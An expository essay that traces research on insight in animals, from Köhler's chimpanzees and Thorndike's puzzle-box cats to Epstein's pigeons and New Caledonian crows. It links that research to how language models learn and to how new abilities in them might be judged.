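# Insight as recombined learning in animals, and how to judge novelty in language models

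## What insight meant, and how animals and language models learn

In psychology, insight is the sudden solution of a problem without visible trial and error. Psychologists also use the word for the mental process they suppose produces such a solution, which is much harder to observe. Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who worked with chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917, brought the term into the study of animals. Most later researchers on the subject have tried either to extend his findings or to explain them by ordinary learning.

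In the best-known test in Köhler's *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), six young chimpanzees were in a room with a wooden box and a banana that hung too high for them to reach. They ignored the box and jumped. One male, Sultan, soon gave up jumping and paced about, then stopped in front of the box. He tipped it towards the banana, climbed on while it was still half a metre short of the right spot, and sprang. He took his first bite about five minutes after Köhler had put up the fruit, but only a few seconds after pausing at the box. When Köhler repeated the test the next day with the box five metres away, Sultan pulled it almost directly under the banana and jumped again.

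Koko, a male of about three, was less consistent. Seeing fruit high on a wall, he gently pushed a nearby box a few times while looking at the fruit, wandered off, came back, and within a quarter of an hour had dragged the box into place and climbed it. A few minutes later Köhler moved the fruit. Koko dragged the box most of the way, stopped as if puzzled, and began knocking it about in a rage. He did not succeed again until nineteen days after his first success. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021), in *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, summarise Köhler's results as cases in which an ape could repeat the right steps immediately after its first success. That fits Sultan but not Koko, whom Köhler described at length because his behaviour varied so much.

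### Trial and error, and Köhler's case against it

Köhler was arguing with Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who had denied that animals reason. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, described shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. Each box opened when the cat did a particular thing, such as clawing a wire loop. A cat new to the box squeezed, bit and clawed at everything until it happened to hit the loop. Over many trials the useless movements dropped out, and the pleasure of getting out "stamped in" the useful one. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape the first time and 7 seconds the twenty-fourth, and after the fourth trial it never needed more than 30. Cats also learned acts that made no sense as a way of getting out. Thorndike opened one box whenever the cat licked itself, and cats learned to lick themselves as soon as they were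 inside.

Köhler accepted this account where an animal could easily hit on the answer by luck, as a cat in a small box can, but he objected to extending it to apes' use of sticks and boxes. Suppose that an ape with no understanding picks up a stick while fruit lies out of reach. To get the fruit, it must move the end of the stick near the fruit, then behind it, then back towards itself, all without dropping the stick. None of the early movements brings any food, so nothing stamps them in, and the whole sequence has to happen by chance. Köhler compared this to a speck of dust, jostled at random by the molecules around it, shooting ten centimetres in a straight line, though he granted that the odds against the ape were less extreme.

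The apes also seldom made random movements while trying to get the fruit. In one test, Köhler tied fruit to the middle of a string that ran at a slant from the bars of the cage to a heavy stone. Pulling along the string achieved nothing, so the ape had to move the string until it was at a right angle to the bars. The chimpanzees pulled either along the string or towards the right angle. Köhler saw no pulls in the directions between, although blind trying should have produced many.

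This is a good argument against one version of trial and error, in which the ape assembles the whole performance out of random fragments. It is weaker if the ape had already learned some useful pieces that were each rewarded separately, such as climbing onto a rock to reach a branch or dragging logs about in play. The ape would then have to join only two or three large pieces by chance. Köhler considered something like this and replied that half a solution earns no food and so teaches the ape nothing. That seems right for a stick that happens to lie behind a banana, but less obviously right for climbing, which may have been rewarded on other occasions.

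Köhler could not rule out earlier learning. The apes had lived for several years in the forests of West Africa before anyone watched them, and Köhler assumed they had all handled sticks there. The records covered only the last six months or more in bare cages, followed by about a year of observation in which Sultan and one other ape used sticks for reaching and jumping, and the rest did less. Köhler conceded that the chance theory would need no further discussion if the animals' lives were known in full from birth. Thorndike had been stricter about this. None of the cats had encountered the latches and loops before, and Thorndike listed an unknown history among the standard faults of stories about clever animals.

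Thorndike's method had its own bias, though. According to *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat* (Graziano, 1956), Köhler thought the puzzle boxes unnatural because a cat that cannot see how the parts connect can succeed only by accident. In one of the boxes, the string from the loop to the bolt did run along the outside, where the cat could not see it. Bertrand Russell joked that American rats rush about frantically and solve the problem by chance, while German rats evolve the solution "out of their inner consciousness" (cited in Dewsbury, 2000).

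### Three definitions of insight

Köhler counted a solution as insight if it appeared complete and "with reference to the whole lay-out of the field". The behaviour had to be continuous and break sharply from whatever came before it, and it had to fit the situation as the animal could survey it from the start. Sultan's pause and quick dash met this criterion, but Köhler said that the same chimpanzees did not meet it when they fumbled with one box on top of another until the pile happened to stand.

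Animal researchers now most often quote the definition of insight that William Thorpe, a British ornithologist, gave in a 1956 book. Thorpe defined insight as either a sudden, new and adaptive response "not arrived at by trial behaviour" or the solving of a problem by a sudden and useful reorganization of experience. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg think that animal researchers have relied too much on the absence of trial and error and paid too little attention to reorganization. Shupe (2024) makes a similar observation in *The irreconcilability of insight* and suggests that this is because an observer can watch for trial and error, whereas reorganization happens inside the animal.

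The American psychologist Norman Maier had made the reorganization central in 1929. In the wording Shupe quotes, this is the ability to spontaneously bring together two elements of past experience that the animal has never associated "by contiguity", meaning by encountering them together. Maier usually called this reasoning, but he also described rats that switched suddenly from random to purposeful behaviour as showing insight.

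In one of the 1929 experiments, which Graziano describes, rats first explored a table top, a wall they could climb, and a set of alleys. They also learned to run from a certain box along a path to food. Maier then put each rat beside the food, separated from it by a wire cage. The rats tried to get through, over and around the cage. Eventually every rat turned away from the food, climbed the wall, went straight to the box and took the path from there. None had run that whole route before.

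Maier later got firmer numbers from a simpler version of the experiment, reported with Curtis in *A Further Analysis of Reasoning in Rats*. They let rats explore three tables joined by raised pathways, fed each rat on one table, then placed it on another. The rat had to choose between the table where it had just eaten and the third one. Maier had earlier found that exploration alone produced no preference, and that a rat needed both the exploration and the separate meal to find its way back. On the first test of the day, the 46 rats chose correctly an average of 18.17 times out of 20, where guessing would give 10. By the third test, the average had fallen to about 16. Maier and Curtis attributed the drop to confusion, because by then a rat was usually choosing between two tables where it had eaten that day.

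Maier defined insight as recombination, in which an animal joins separately learned skills or facts into a sequence it never learned as a sequence. Later critics used the same fact to argue against insight, saying that once the pieces and their origins are known, there is nothing left for the word to describe.

Epstein (1985) recounts in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* that a psychologist named Dashiell offered simple explanations of Maier's results as early as 1930. Clark Hull, an American learning theorist, took up the argument in 1935. Hull agreed with Maier that simple association could not explain the rats' behaviour, but objected that Maier's talk of patterns merely restated "the fact of problem solution in a new terminology". Hull's own explanation, as Graziano sets it out, begins with a rat that learns to run from box U to food. Box U comes to prompt small anticipatory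 eating movements. Later the rat, now thirsty, learns to run from a starting box to water in box U, and down a different alley to water in box H. The water rewards the anticipatory eating along with the run, so the alley to U acquires a pull towards food and the alley to H does not. If the rat is then placed in the starting box hungry, with its direct path to the food blocked, it should choose U and run the old path from there. This explanation works only if the runs to food come first in training. On Maier's account the order should make no difference, so an experimenter could test the two accounts by varying it.

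Maier and Schneirla (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, still drew a qualitative line between learning and reasoning, the capacity to solve problems "by combining previously disparate experiences". Epstein, like Hull, thought that simpler processes could explain such solutions. He pointed to pigeons that solved Köhler's box-and-banana problem after learning its parts separately. But he found Hull's account nearly as speculative as Maier's and proposed other learning principles instead. Much of this dispute is about how to define insight. A rat that combines two old experiences through a known learning process has insight in Maier's sense, but not for anyone who reserves the word for what such processes cannot explain.

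### The basic terms of learning

The critics' explanations use a few ideas about associative learning, which means learning links between stimuli, actions and outcomes by experiencing them together. Most of the examples come from Thorndike's puzzle boxes.

Reinforcement is the strengthening of an action by reward. If a cat claws the loop and the door opens to a meal, the cat claws the loop sooner next time. Extinction is the weakening of an action when the reward stops. If Thorndike had cut the string behind the loop, the cat would have kept clawing for a while and then gradually given up. Generalization is the spread of a learned action to new but similar circumstances. Thorndike noticed that a cat that had clawed its way out of one box was more inclined to claw at things in the next, even though a different device held that door shut.

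Chaining links actions so that the result of one is the cue for the next. In one of the boxes, the cat had to pull a loop at the back, which freed a bolt, and then knock away a piece of board that still held the door. Once the cat had mastered the box, the freed bolt was its cue to go for the board. The cat learned this chain in order, through practice. Epstein argues that chains can also form without practice, because an action changes what is in front of the animal, and the new scene may call up an action it learned on a different occasion. If that is right, ordinary learning can produce a sequence that nobody taught.

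None of these processes requires means-end understanding, which is choosing an action because of what it will make possible, and not only because it was rewarded before. The cats that licked themselves to open a door can hardly have had it. It is harder to tell whether Sultan had it when he went for the box, because an ape whose habits happened to suit the problem might do exactly the same thing as one that understood it.

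### How a language model learns

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large number of adjustable values that start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code through the program. At each point in the text, a training algorithm computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the error is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

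The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

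Reinforcement learning in language models resembles the learning of Thorndike's cats in that success makes an act more probable. But a cat starts with instinctive scrabbling, whereas a model has already been pretrained on more text than any person could read, and its first attempts are often sensible.

That reading also brings back Köhler's difficulty with the forest. When a model solves a problem, its training data may have contained both the problem and the answer, which researchers call contamination if the problem comes from a test. The data may instead have contained a similar problem, so the model only had to generalize. Or the data may have contained all the parts of the solution but never in combination. Suppose one document names the town where a novelist was born, another names the river that runs through that town, and no document mentions the novelist and the river together. A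 model that can name the river that runs through the novelist's birthplace has done something close to what Maier's rats did.

Köhler could not go back and check what Sultan had done during his years in the forest, but researchers with access to a language model's training data can search it. Companies seldom grant that access, however, and a search for exact wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation.

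The old argument about apes and rats leaves two questions open for language models. The first is what should count as new when every part of a performance may have a source somewhere in the training history. The second, more practical question is whether we should consider a model less dangerous if someone shows that its ability comes from its training, by recombination or by something simpler.

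## Pigeons whose whole training was controlled

Robert Epstein, a psychologist then at Harvard, avoided Köhler's difficulty of not knowing what his animals had already learned by choosing an animal with almost no relevant experience. Pigeons do not normally push objects towards a target or climb on one thing to reach another, so a laboratory pigeon that does either has probably learned it from the experimenter. In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues taught pigeons the parts of the box-and-banana problem separately, left out some parts for some birds, and then gave the birds the problem.

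### The eleven birds

The researchers used eleven adult male pigeons, hungry enough to work for grain. Most had been in other experiments, but none had faced a problem of this kind. The equipment was a wire-mesh chamber, 69 centimetres across for most of the birds, with a food dispenser, a cardboard box 8 centimetres high and a toy banana 7 centimetres long.

In the full training, a bird learned to push the box towards a green spot at the foot of the chamber wall. The researchers first rewarded any push, and then pecks at the spot. Next they ran a thin wire through the chamber so that the box could only slide along a straight line, and fed the bird for looking at the spot and then pushing the box towards it. Finally they removed the wire and gradually increased the distance. One bird became proficient in four weeks and another in eight. The researchers also withheld food for pushing when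 the spot was absent, until the bird stopped doing it. The banana was never in the chamber during this part of the training.

Over the same weeks, the bird learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana hanging above it. During this training the box was fixed to the floor, and the bird got no reward for pushing it. The researchers also left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping or flying at the banana.

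In the test, the banana hung 41 centimetres above the floor near the chamber wall. The box stood some distance away, and there was no green spot. Three birds with the full training behaved very similarly. Each stretched towards the banana, turned about, and looked back and forth between the banana and the box. Then it rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, looking up and correcting its course. It stopped near the banana, climbed up and pecked. Epstein later gave the times as 49, 67 and 101 seconds.

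A fourth bird with the same training took 24 minutes. The researchers blamed the 1,000 watts of lighting they had added for filming. They turned it down after 20 minutes, and the bird solved the problem just under four minutes later. The other seven birds had each missed some part of the training.

| What the birds had learned | Number of birds | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing to a target, climbing and pecking, not jumping | 4 | Three solved it in 49 to 101 seconds, one in 24 minutes |
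| Pushing to a target, climbing and pecking, with jumping left alone | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
| Pecking but not climbing | 2 | Stretched towards the banana but did not reach it |
| Climbing and pecking but not pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed aimlessly; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |

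The bird that still jumped behaved most like Sultan, who also jumped in vain before turning to the box. The two birds that had never learned to climb had an easier test, because the box was already under the banana. Even so, neither reached the banana in ten-minute sessions, though one stumbled onto the box and fell off.

The most useful comparison is with the birds that could climb, peck and push the box, and lacked only the habit of pushing it towards a target. They pushed the box over much of the floor and rarely looked up. One of them happened to stop in the right place, then climbed and pecked. This is roughly how an animal that already has the main skills succeeds by chance, and it took more than eight times as long as the slowest of the three quick solutions. With two birds in each group, the researchers said only that climbing and directed pushing were "probably critical".

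*Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving* (1984), Epstein's letter to *Nature* later that year, was less careful. It answered a psychologist named Pastore, who had complained that the pigeon paper ignored an earlier experiment with a canary. Epstein replied that the canary had needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into place, whereas all three pigeons with the relevant training had succeeded the first time. The contrast with the canary is fair, but the letter leaves out a fourth pigeon that had the full training and took 24 minutes.

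### Why the birds pushed towards the banana

Epstein and colleagues offered a tentative moment-by-moment explanation of the successful performances. The test scene contained something close to the cue for pecking the banana and something close to the cue for pushing the box. The two tendencies competed, which made the birds look confused at first. Reaching for the banana soon faded because the birds had already learned that it earned no food when the banana was out of reach. When the bird then turned to face the box, it saw nearly what it had seen when pushing earned food, so it began to push. Once the box was under the banana, the bird saw its usual cue for climbing and pecking, so it stopped pushing and climbed. Epstein used the term "automatic chaining" for this last step, in which a chain of behaviors forms without practice.

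The researchers did not know why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, when they had only practised with a green spot. They suspected functional generalization, in which an animal treats two things alike because both have been linked to reward, not because they look alike. A pilot study supported this. Two birds that had learned to push towards the spot, but had never pecked the banana, did not push towards the banana in a test. The researchers then rewarded them for pecking it. In a second test, both birds looked at the banana, pushed the box towards it and stopped nearby, but neither climbed. The paper also mentions the simpler possibility that the urge to peck at the banana strengthened any pushes that happened to go towards it.

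The start of the pushing is harder to explain than the paper suggests. The birds had learned not to push the box when there was no green spot or when the banana was present, and both were true here. The explanation works better if the displaced banana was already substituting for the spot when the pushing began, but then it depends even more on the step that the researchers could not explain. Someone who believed that the pigeons understood the problem would point to the same step, since choosing where to push the box is most of the solution.

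Better evidence on this point came from Luciano (1991), in *Problem Solving Behavior*, who tested five pigeons that had never been in a laboratory study. Luciano taught three of them to push the box towards the spot and the other two to push it away. After the birds had also learned to peck the banana, the three pushed the box towards it in the test, while one of the other two repeatedly pushed the box away from it. That bird had not yet learned to climb, so it had no reason to want the box under the banana. But if the banana had simply attracted the pushes, the bird should have pushed towards it. It seems to have applied to the banana what it had learned to do with the spot.

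The fifth bird pushed in no particular direction, although it had both of the experiences that Epstein thought were enough. Luciano noticed that during training this bird had usually faced the spot without pecking it. Only 27.7 per cent of its rewarded pushing sequences included a direct peck at the spot, compared with 47.9 to 82.7 per cent for the other birds. The birds had earned food from the banana only by pecking it, so they may have found it easier to treat the spot as equivalent to the banana if they had pecked the spot too. Luciano offered this as a hypothesis, and five birds are too few to confirm it.

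Nobody had taught the birds to push towards the banana. Epstein and colleagues stressed that they had never rewarded pushing in the banana's presence, had deliberately extinguished it, and had removed the spot for the test. They concluded that the performances were "genuinely novel" and met Köhler's standards of suddenness, directness and continuity. They saw no conflict between this and explaining the performances by ordinary learning.

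### Three and four separate skills

In the 1984 experiment, the birds learned climbing and pecking as a single routine, because they had always done one straight after the other. A bird with the full training therefore had only one new connection to make, between pushing and that routine. Epstein next tested a pigeon that had learned climbing and pecking separately and had never seen a box under a banana. Over 39 sessions, it had learned to push the box to the spot, to peck a banana hanging within reach, and to climb onto a box with nothing above it.

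The bird solved the problem in 59.5 seconds, as fast as the earlier birds, but much less smoothly. The box came near the banana after about 34 seconds, but the bird kept nudging it back and forth instead of climbing. At 50 seconds it climbed onto the box, facing the wrong way. It made a preening movement, stumbled, flapped, looked down, turned to the right, saw the banana, and pecked it. Epstein judged this "not especially 'insightful'", because Köhler had required a smooth and continuous performance.

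Epstein attributed the awkwardness to the missing experience. The sight of a box under a banana was not a cue for this bird to stop pushing. If it overshot, it turned back toward the banana, as it would have toward the spot. When pushing had gone unrewarded for long enough, an older habit returned and the bird climbed. Epstein called this resurgence, the return of previously rewarded actions when a more recent one stops being rewarded. On this reading, the bird climbed because pushing had gone unrewarded, not in order to peck the banana it then faced.

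In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), Epstein added a door. One bird learned, in separate periods, to open the door, to climb, to peck the banana and to push the box. For the test, the box was behind the closed door, which was clear plastic. The bird began to peck the door open after about 10 seconds, but it kept pecking once the door was open and did not start pushing the box out until 107 seconds. Halfway across the chamber it climbed up and stretched towards the banana, got down, pecked the door again, and climbed a second time in the same place. Then it pushed the box the rest of the way and moved it to and fro near the banana for more than 50 seconds, before climbing and pecking the banana at 237 seconds. This was Epstein's only attempt with four skills.

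These experiments were part of a wider project that Epstein called generativity theory, in which new behaviour comes from several old behaviours competing at once. Their probabilities change as some go unrewarded, as older ones resurge, and as each action changes what the animal can see. *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It* (1985) describes generativity theory as a formal theory that had helped both to engineer intelligent performances in animals and to predict them in people. Epstein also wrote equations and a computer model for it, but the published explanations of the pigeons' behaviour are mostly verbal and came after the fact. The same principles would also have explained the box getting stuck behind the open door, which Epstein said could easily have happened. Running explicit learning rules on simulated pigeons is a stricter test, because the rules have to produce the behaviour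 on their own.

Luciano's results also show that having all the skills does not guarantee success. Three of the five birds learned to push towards the spot, to climb and to peck, as separate skills. One solved the problem on its first trial, even though Luciano had never extinguished its jumping, so extinguishing jumping, as Epstein did, was evidently not essential. On two further trials without food, the same bird's performance became disjointed, and on one it stood on the box with its back to the banana. Köhler's Koko also lost a solution soon after finding it. The other two birds never put the whole sequence together in the final test. They repeatedly stopped pushing to try something else.

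Luciano suspected that the two birds failed because of the balance of their past rewards. One had earned food for 2,183 pushing sequences and only 374 climbs, so pushing was likely to displace the other behaviors. Both birds faced the harder version of the problem, in which climbing and pecking were learned separately, so their failure does not contradict the 1984 result. But it makes Epstein's single successes with three and four skills look less dependable.

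### A replication, and a choice between two boxes

More than twenty years later, Cook and Fowler (2013) repeated the original version with two birds and a wooden box in *"Insight" in pigeons*. The first bird failed. It pushed the box around nearly the whole arena for 20 minutes. The box was often close to the banana, and the bird looked at the banana several times, but the bird never stopped to climb onto the box.

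When Cook and Fowler reread the 1984 paper, they noticed that Epstein's group had extinguished pushing when the spot was absent, a step missing from their own bird's training. Their bird had also received food the moment the box touched the target, a black dot in this experiment, so it may simply have learned to keep pushing until food arrived. They therefore added two five-minute periods without the dot to each session, during which pushing produced no food. They also made the bird wait two seconds for its food after it had brought the box to the dot. After six sessions of this, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. The second bird had the revised training before its first test and solved the problem in 166 seconds.

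This episode is some of the best evidence in the series that details of training matter. The bird nominally had the same skills throughout, but it went from pushing aimlessly to solving the problem directly after a small change in what it had learned about when to stop. However, this was only one bird, and it had already spent 20 minutes with the problem.

Cook and Fowler next taught both birds to stand on a box that was painted red and fixed to the floor, but never taught them to push it. In the test, both birds moved the red box under the banana and climbed up, taking 470 and 586 seconds. Each bird's first contact with the box in the test was a push, although standing on it was the only thing that had ever earned the bird food with that box. This could mean that the birds had some general idea of what boxes are for. It could equally mean that pushing had generalized from the wooden box,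 which was the same size and shape.

Cook and Fowler used two boxes to try to separate means-end understanding from old habits. Both boxes were blue and the same size, but one had a flat top, while the other had an upturned funnel and blunt metal prongs that kept a bird from standing on it. The pigeons learned to push both to the dot, for the same food and about equally quickly. They practised standing only on other boxes. In the test, both blue boxes were in the arena and the banana was out of reach. A bird with means-end understanding should use the flat box and ignore the other, while a bird guided only by old habits should push both, because pushing either had brought the same reward.

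One of the two birds from the first experiment took this test twice. It pushed both boxes around but never reached the banana. In the first test, it moved the useless box 138 centimetres and the flat one 108.

A new bird did better, reaching the banana in all three of its two-box tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. In the first test it knocked the pronged box towards the edge early on and mostly moved the flat one, but in the second it spent most of the first two minutes on the useless pronged box. When Cook and Fowler gave it the flat box alone, it needed only 24 seconds. They also checked that it could tell the boxes apart, and by the end of one session it had learned to push only the pronged box for food. A third bird failed both of its tests, but it hardly touched the boxes, and nobody had checked whether it could solve the problem with just one box.

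The birds' loss of direction is more striking than their choice of box. With one ordinary box present, 86 to 100 per cent of a successful bird's movements of the box brought it closer to the banana. With two boxes present, 48 to 75 per cent of movements of the flat box did so. Cook and Fowler prefer the explanation that two equally rewarded objects repeatedly prompted the same action, so the birds never moved smoothly from pushing to climbing. They also allow that the novelty of seeing two rewarded boxes together may have held the birds' attention.

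That second possibility weakens the test, because a bird could know what a box is for and still be distracted by two of them. The pigeons also had little chance to learn that the prongs prevented standing, since they had practised standing on other boxes. Cook and Fowler reply that the need for such direct experience "is partly the point", and a person would see the difficulty with a funnel at a glance. Still, Shupe goes too far in saying that these controls show conclusively that the pigeons' behaviour was purely associative. Cook and Fowler wrote only that pigeons "may not possess a strong appreciation" of how means relate to ends. They also said, nearly thirty years after the first experiment, that it still needed explaining why the birds chose to push the box to the banana.

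### What the pigeons imply about apes, and whether they had insight

These experiments are strong because the experimenters could leave out one part of a pigeon's training and see what changed. Pigeons that had not learned to climb did not climb, those that had not learned to push did not push, and those that had learned to push, but never towards a target, pushed aimlessly. The experiments also show that an animal can produce a sudden, direct and continuous solution when all its relevant skills have a known origin, so such a solution cannot by itself establish that Sultan understood the box.

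The pigeon experiments do not establish that Sultan solved his problem as the pigeons did. Epstein and colleagues suggested that their account might extend to chimpanzees and children, who have "probably" had similar experiences before they succeed. That is plausible for climbing and moving objects. But nobody spent weeks rewarding Sultan with food for pushing boxes to a target, and an ape might combine less structured experiences by some other process. No one has given Sultan's problem to a chimpanzee whose past experience was recorded as completely as the pigeons' was.

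In a 1986 reply, *Is Insight Merely Response Chaining?*, Ellen and Pate objected to Epstein's reduction of problem solving to linked habits. They concluded that the disagreement was one of attitude and that experiments could not settle it. This seems too pessimistic, because the two sides predicted different behaviour in the two-box test. That test was imperfect, and a version in which the birds had practised standing on the flat box would be fairer.

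Emery (2013), who studies the crow family, makes the bluntest objection in *Insight, imagination and invention*. Emery requires an insightful action to be spontaneous, new, functional, and adapted from earlier behaviour that was similar but not the same. In a passage that Shupe quotes, Emery argues that the pigeons' behaviour met none of these criteria. In Emery's view, the behaviour came from training, the pigeons already knew how to peck and push, they earned no reward for it, and they reused old actions without adapting them.

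The point about reward is weak. The experimenters withheld food during the test, and the pigeons could not have known beforehand that this would happen. The birds did reach the banana, which was the task they were set.

Whether the behaviour was new depends on how finely one describes it. In *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into Behavioral Laboratory* (1986), Epstein noted that no two lever presses are identical if we look closely enough, while under a coarse enough description Mozart did nothing new when he wrote another symphony. Emery describes the pigeons' behaviour at the level of the single peck, where it was old. But the sequence was new, and so was pushing towards a banana instead of a spot, which looks like at least a small adaptation of an old action. At Emery's level of description, Sultan did nothing new either, since chimpanzees already drag things and climb on them.

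The objection about training is stronger, because the experimenters chose exactly the skills that the solution needed. But they taught only the skills, not the sequence. If teaching the skills is enough to rule out insight, then researchers could find insight only in animals whose histories they didn't fully know.

Emery also counts being goal-directed as part of being functional, and it seems doubtful that the pigeons were. One bird pushed a box it could not stand on as readily as one it could, and another climbed up facing the wrong way. The quick solvers of 1984 still had insight by Maier's definition, which requires only the joining of separate experiences. They probably did not if insight requires means-end understanding, though the evidence against them comes from a handful of birds.

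## Tests of apes and crows whose past is only partly known

Sceptics about animal insight often argue that a clever performance has a simpler explanation. For Epstein's pigeons that explanation was specific, because the experimenters had taught the birds each skill themselves. The past of apes and crows is usually only partly recorded, and researchers have offered three different simple explanations for what they do in tests. The animal may have learned something useful before the test. It may be learning during the test, because each action visibly brings the food nearer. Or it may be doing something that its species does anyway, partly by inheritance.

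A crow might solve a problem through earlier learning, learning during the test, or inheriting the crucial movement. All three explanations count against insight as a special mental process, but only earlier learning would make the solution a recombination of learned skills. Evidence for either of the other two does not support the general claim that animal insight is recombined learning.

### Earlier experience: sticks and a collapsing platform

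Herbert Birch, an American psychologist, ran the classic test of earlier experience and published it in 1945 as *The Relation of Previous Experience to Insightful Problem-Solving*. Birch gave six young captive chimpanzees a stick and placed food out of reach, so that they had to rake it in. Only two succeeded within half an hour, and one of those already used sticks regularly. Birch then let the chimpanzees play with sticks for three days. Afterwards, all six solved the problem within about 20 seconds.

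Birch's result suggests that the unrecorded years Köhler's apes spent in the forest may have mattered a great deal. But Birch's chimpanzees were also facing the problem for the second time, and there was no comparison group that waited three days without sticks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from play.

It is also unclear what these apes learned, since they were only playing, not being trained like Epstein's pigeons. They may have picked up particular movements, such as sweeping things along the ground, or formed a more general idea that a stick makes the arm longer. An ape that reaches for a stick because of that idea has means-end understanding, so a solution can depend on earlier experience and still involve understanding.

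Most of the later experiments used the New Caledonian crow, a bird from the south-west Pacific that makes hooked tools out of twigs in the wild. In *The Role of Experience in Problem Solving and Innovative Tool Use*, von Bayern, Heathcote and colleagues (2009) gave these crows a box with food on a platform inside. A stone dropped down a tube made the platform collapse and release the food. The researchers first checked that the crows had no tendency to drop stones into holes. Some crows then learned to drop stones. Others, without any stone training, learned that the platform collapsed when they pushed it with their beaks. Once the platform was out of reach, crows with either kind of experience solved the problem by dropping stones.

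The crows that had only pushed the platform with their beaks had to generalize further than Epstein's pigeons, because they had to use a stone instead of the beak. They may have learned that the platform needed a hard push and known that heavy falling objects push hard, or they may have learned only that something had to touch the platform. Only a crow that understood force should prefer heavy objects to light ones.

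In *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) tested this with 12 wild-caught crows. After each crow had pushed the platform 30 times with its beak, the researchers put the tube back and laid out ten small blocks. Five weighed 15 grams, enough to collapse the platform, and five weighed 1 gram, which was too little. The crows could tell the blocks apart by colour, and almost none preferred either kind before the test.

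Only two crows dropped a block. One dropped a single light block, got no food, and stopped. The other earned food in ten trials, but dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones in those trials. The researchers then trained the remaining eleven crows, including the one that had stopped, to drop stones. Afterwards those crows picked up a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials, so the earlier mistakes did not come from an inability to notice weight.

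This is good evidence that a crow can invent stone dropping without thinking about force, although both inventors were juveniles, and Neilands and colleagues acknowledge that an adult might have done better. They also suggest that a crow may first solve the task by accident. It may put a block into the tube to reach the food, find the block too short, and let go. A habit of poking things into holes would make this accident likely.

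The ten crows that never dropped a block count against the view that the right earlier experience is enough. One difference from the 2009 experiment may explain some of the failures. Von Bayern's crows had to put their beaks into a short tube to push the platform, so they may have learned to insert things into tubes, whereas Neilands and colleagues removed the tube during training. This difference would matter a lot to a bird that was reusing an old action, but hardly at all to one that understood force. A small change in training similarly turned Cook and Fowler's aimless pigeon into a successful one.

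### Feedback while the animal acts

In the string-pulling problem, food hangs from a perch on a long string. The bird has to pull up some string with its beak, step on it to stop it slipping back, and repeat this until it can reach the food. Some crows and parrots solve the problem within seconds of first touching the string, which has long made it a favourite example of insight.

In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) proposed that the bird solves the problem while pulling, because seeing the meat move closer after each pull and step rewards it for repeating them. To disrupt this feedback, they hung the string through a hole 3 centimetres wide in a sheet of plywood. A crow could then see the meat only from straight above, where it is hard to judge whether something is getting closer, and couldn't see it at all after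 moving away from the hole. They tested twelve wild-caught crows in three groups of four.

| Experience before the test with the hole | Result over ten trials |
|---|---|
| Ten trials with an ordinary hanging string | All four got the meat, between 2 and 9 times each |
| None with hanging food | One got the meat, first on its fifth trial |
| None with hanging food, but a mirror showed the meat from the side | Two got the meat, six times each |

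On the ordinary string, three of the four experienced crows had succeeded on their first trial, and two of those three had tried only pulling and stepping. After their first successful pull and step, they followed 96 per cent of their pulls with a step. With the hole, they did so after only 56 per cent of pulls and made ten times as many errors. They made errors in 63 per cent of attempts when they had not looked down the hole first, but in only 9 per cent when they had. One of the crows with no experience pulled the string 188 times without ever stepping on it.

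Taylor and colleagues take the drop as evidence against insight, because a crow that had worked out the problem in its head could have carried on without a good view. But the drop is equally hard to explain by recombined learning, since a crow that had combined pulling and stepping into a reliable habit should also have been able to carry on. If the feedback account is right, these crows were being rewarded for each pull as they made it, rather than planning or replaying something they had learned.

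The evidence is limited, though. All four experienced crows got worse, but a comparison of two performances by only four birds could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The setup with the hole also differed in other ways, since the string hung from a short piece of branch on a platform instead of a long perch. The mirror result comes from two crows, one of which succeeded twice with its back to the mirror.

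Taylor, Knaebe and Gray (2012), in *An end to insight?*, removed the feedback more completely. They laid two strings flat, in loops, so that the first pulls would not move the food. Both strings had meat at the far end, but one had a visible 10-centimetre gap. No crow significantly preferred the connected string, and all but one failed to get the food even once. People given the same task succeeded, but they have a lifetime's experience of string, which weakens the comparison. In the Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012), Taylor said that crows "react in the moment" to the effects of their actions.

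In *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids*, Jacobs (2017) points out that most of the crows in the 2012 study stopped taking part after some trials. Jacobs and two colleagues gave a similar test to chimpanzees, orangutans and several species of corvid, the family that includes crows, ravens, rooks and jays. Three apes and two New Caledonian crows chose the connected coiled string more often than expected by chance. Most of the corvids chose at random, even when the strings were straight, but they gave up pulling more often when they had picked the broken string. Jacobs concludes that the birds were bad at choosing between strings but could tell whether a string was worth pulling once they had hold of it. If so, the 2012 test may have measured the wrong ability.

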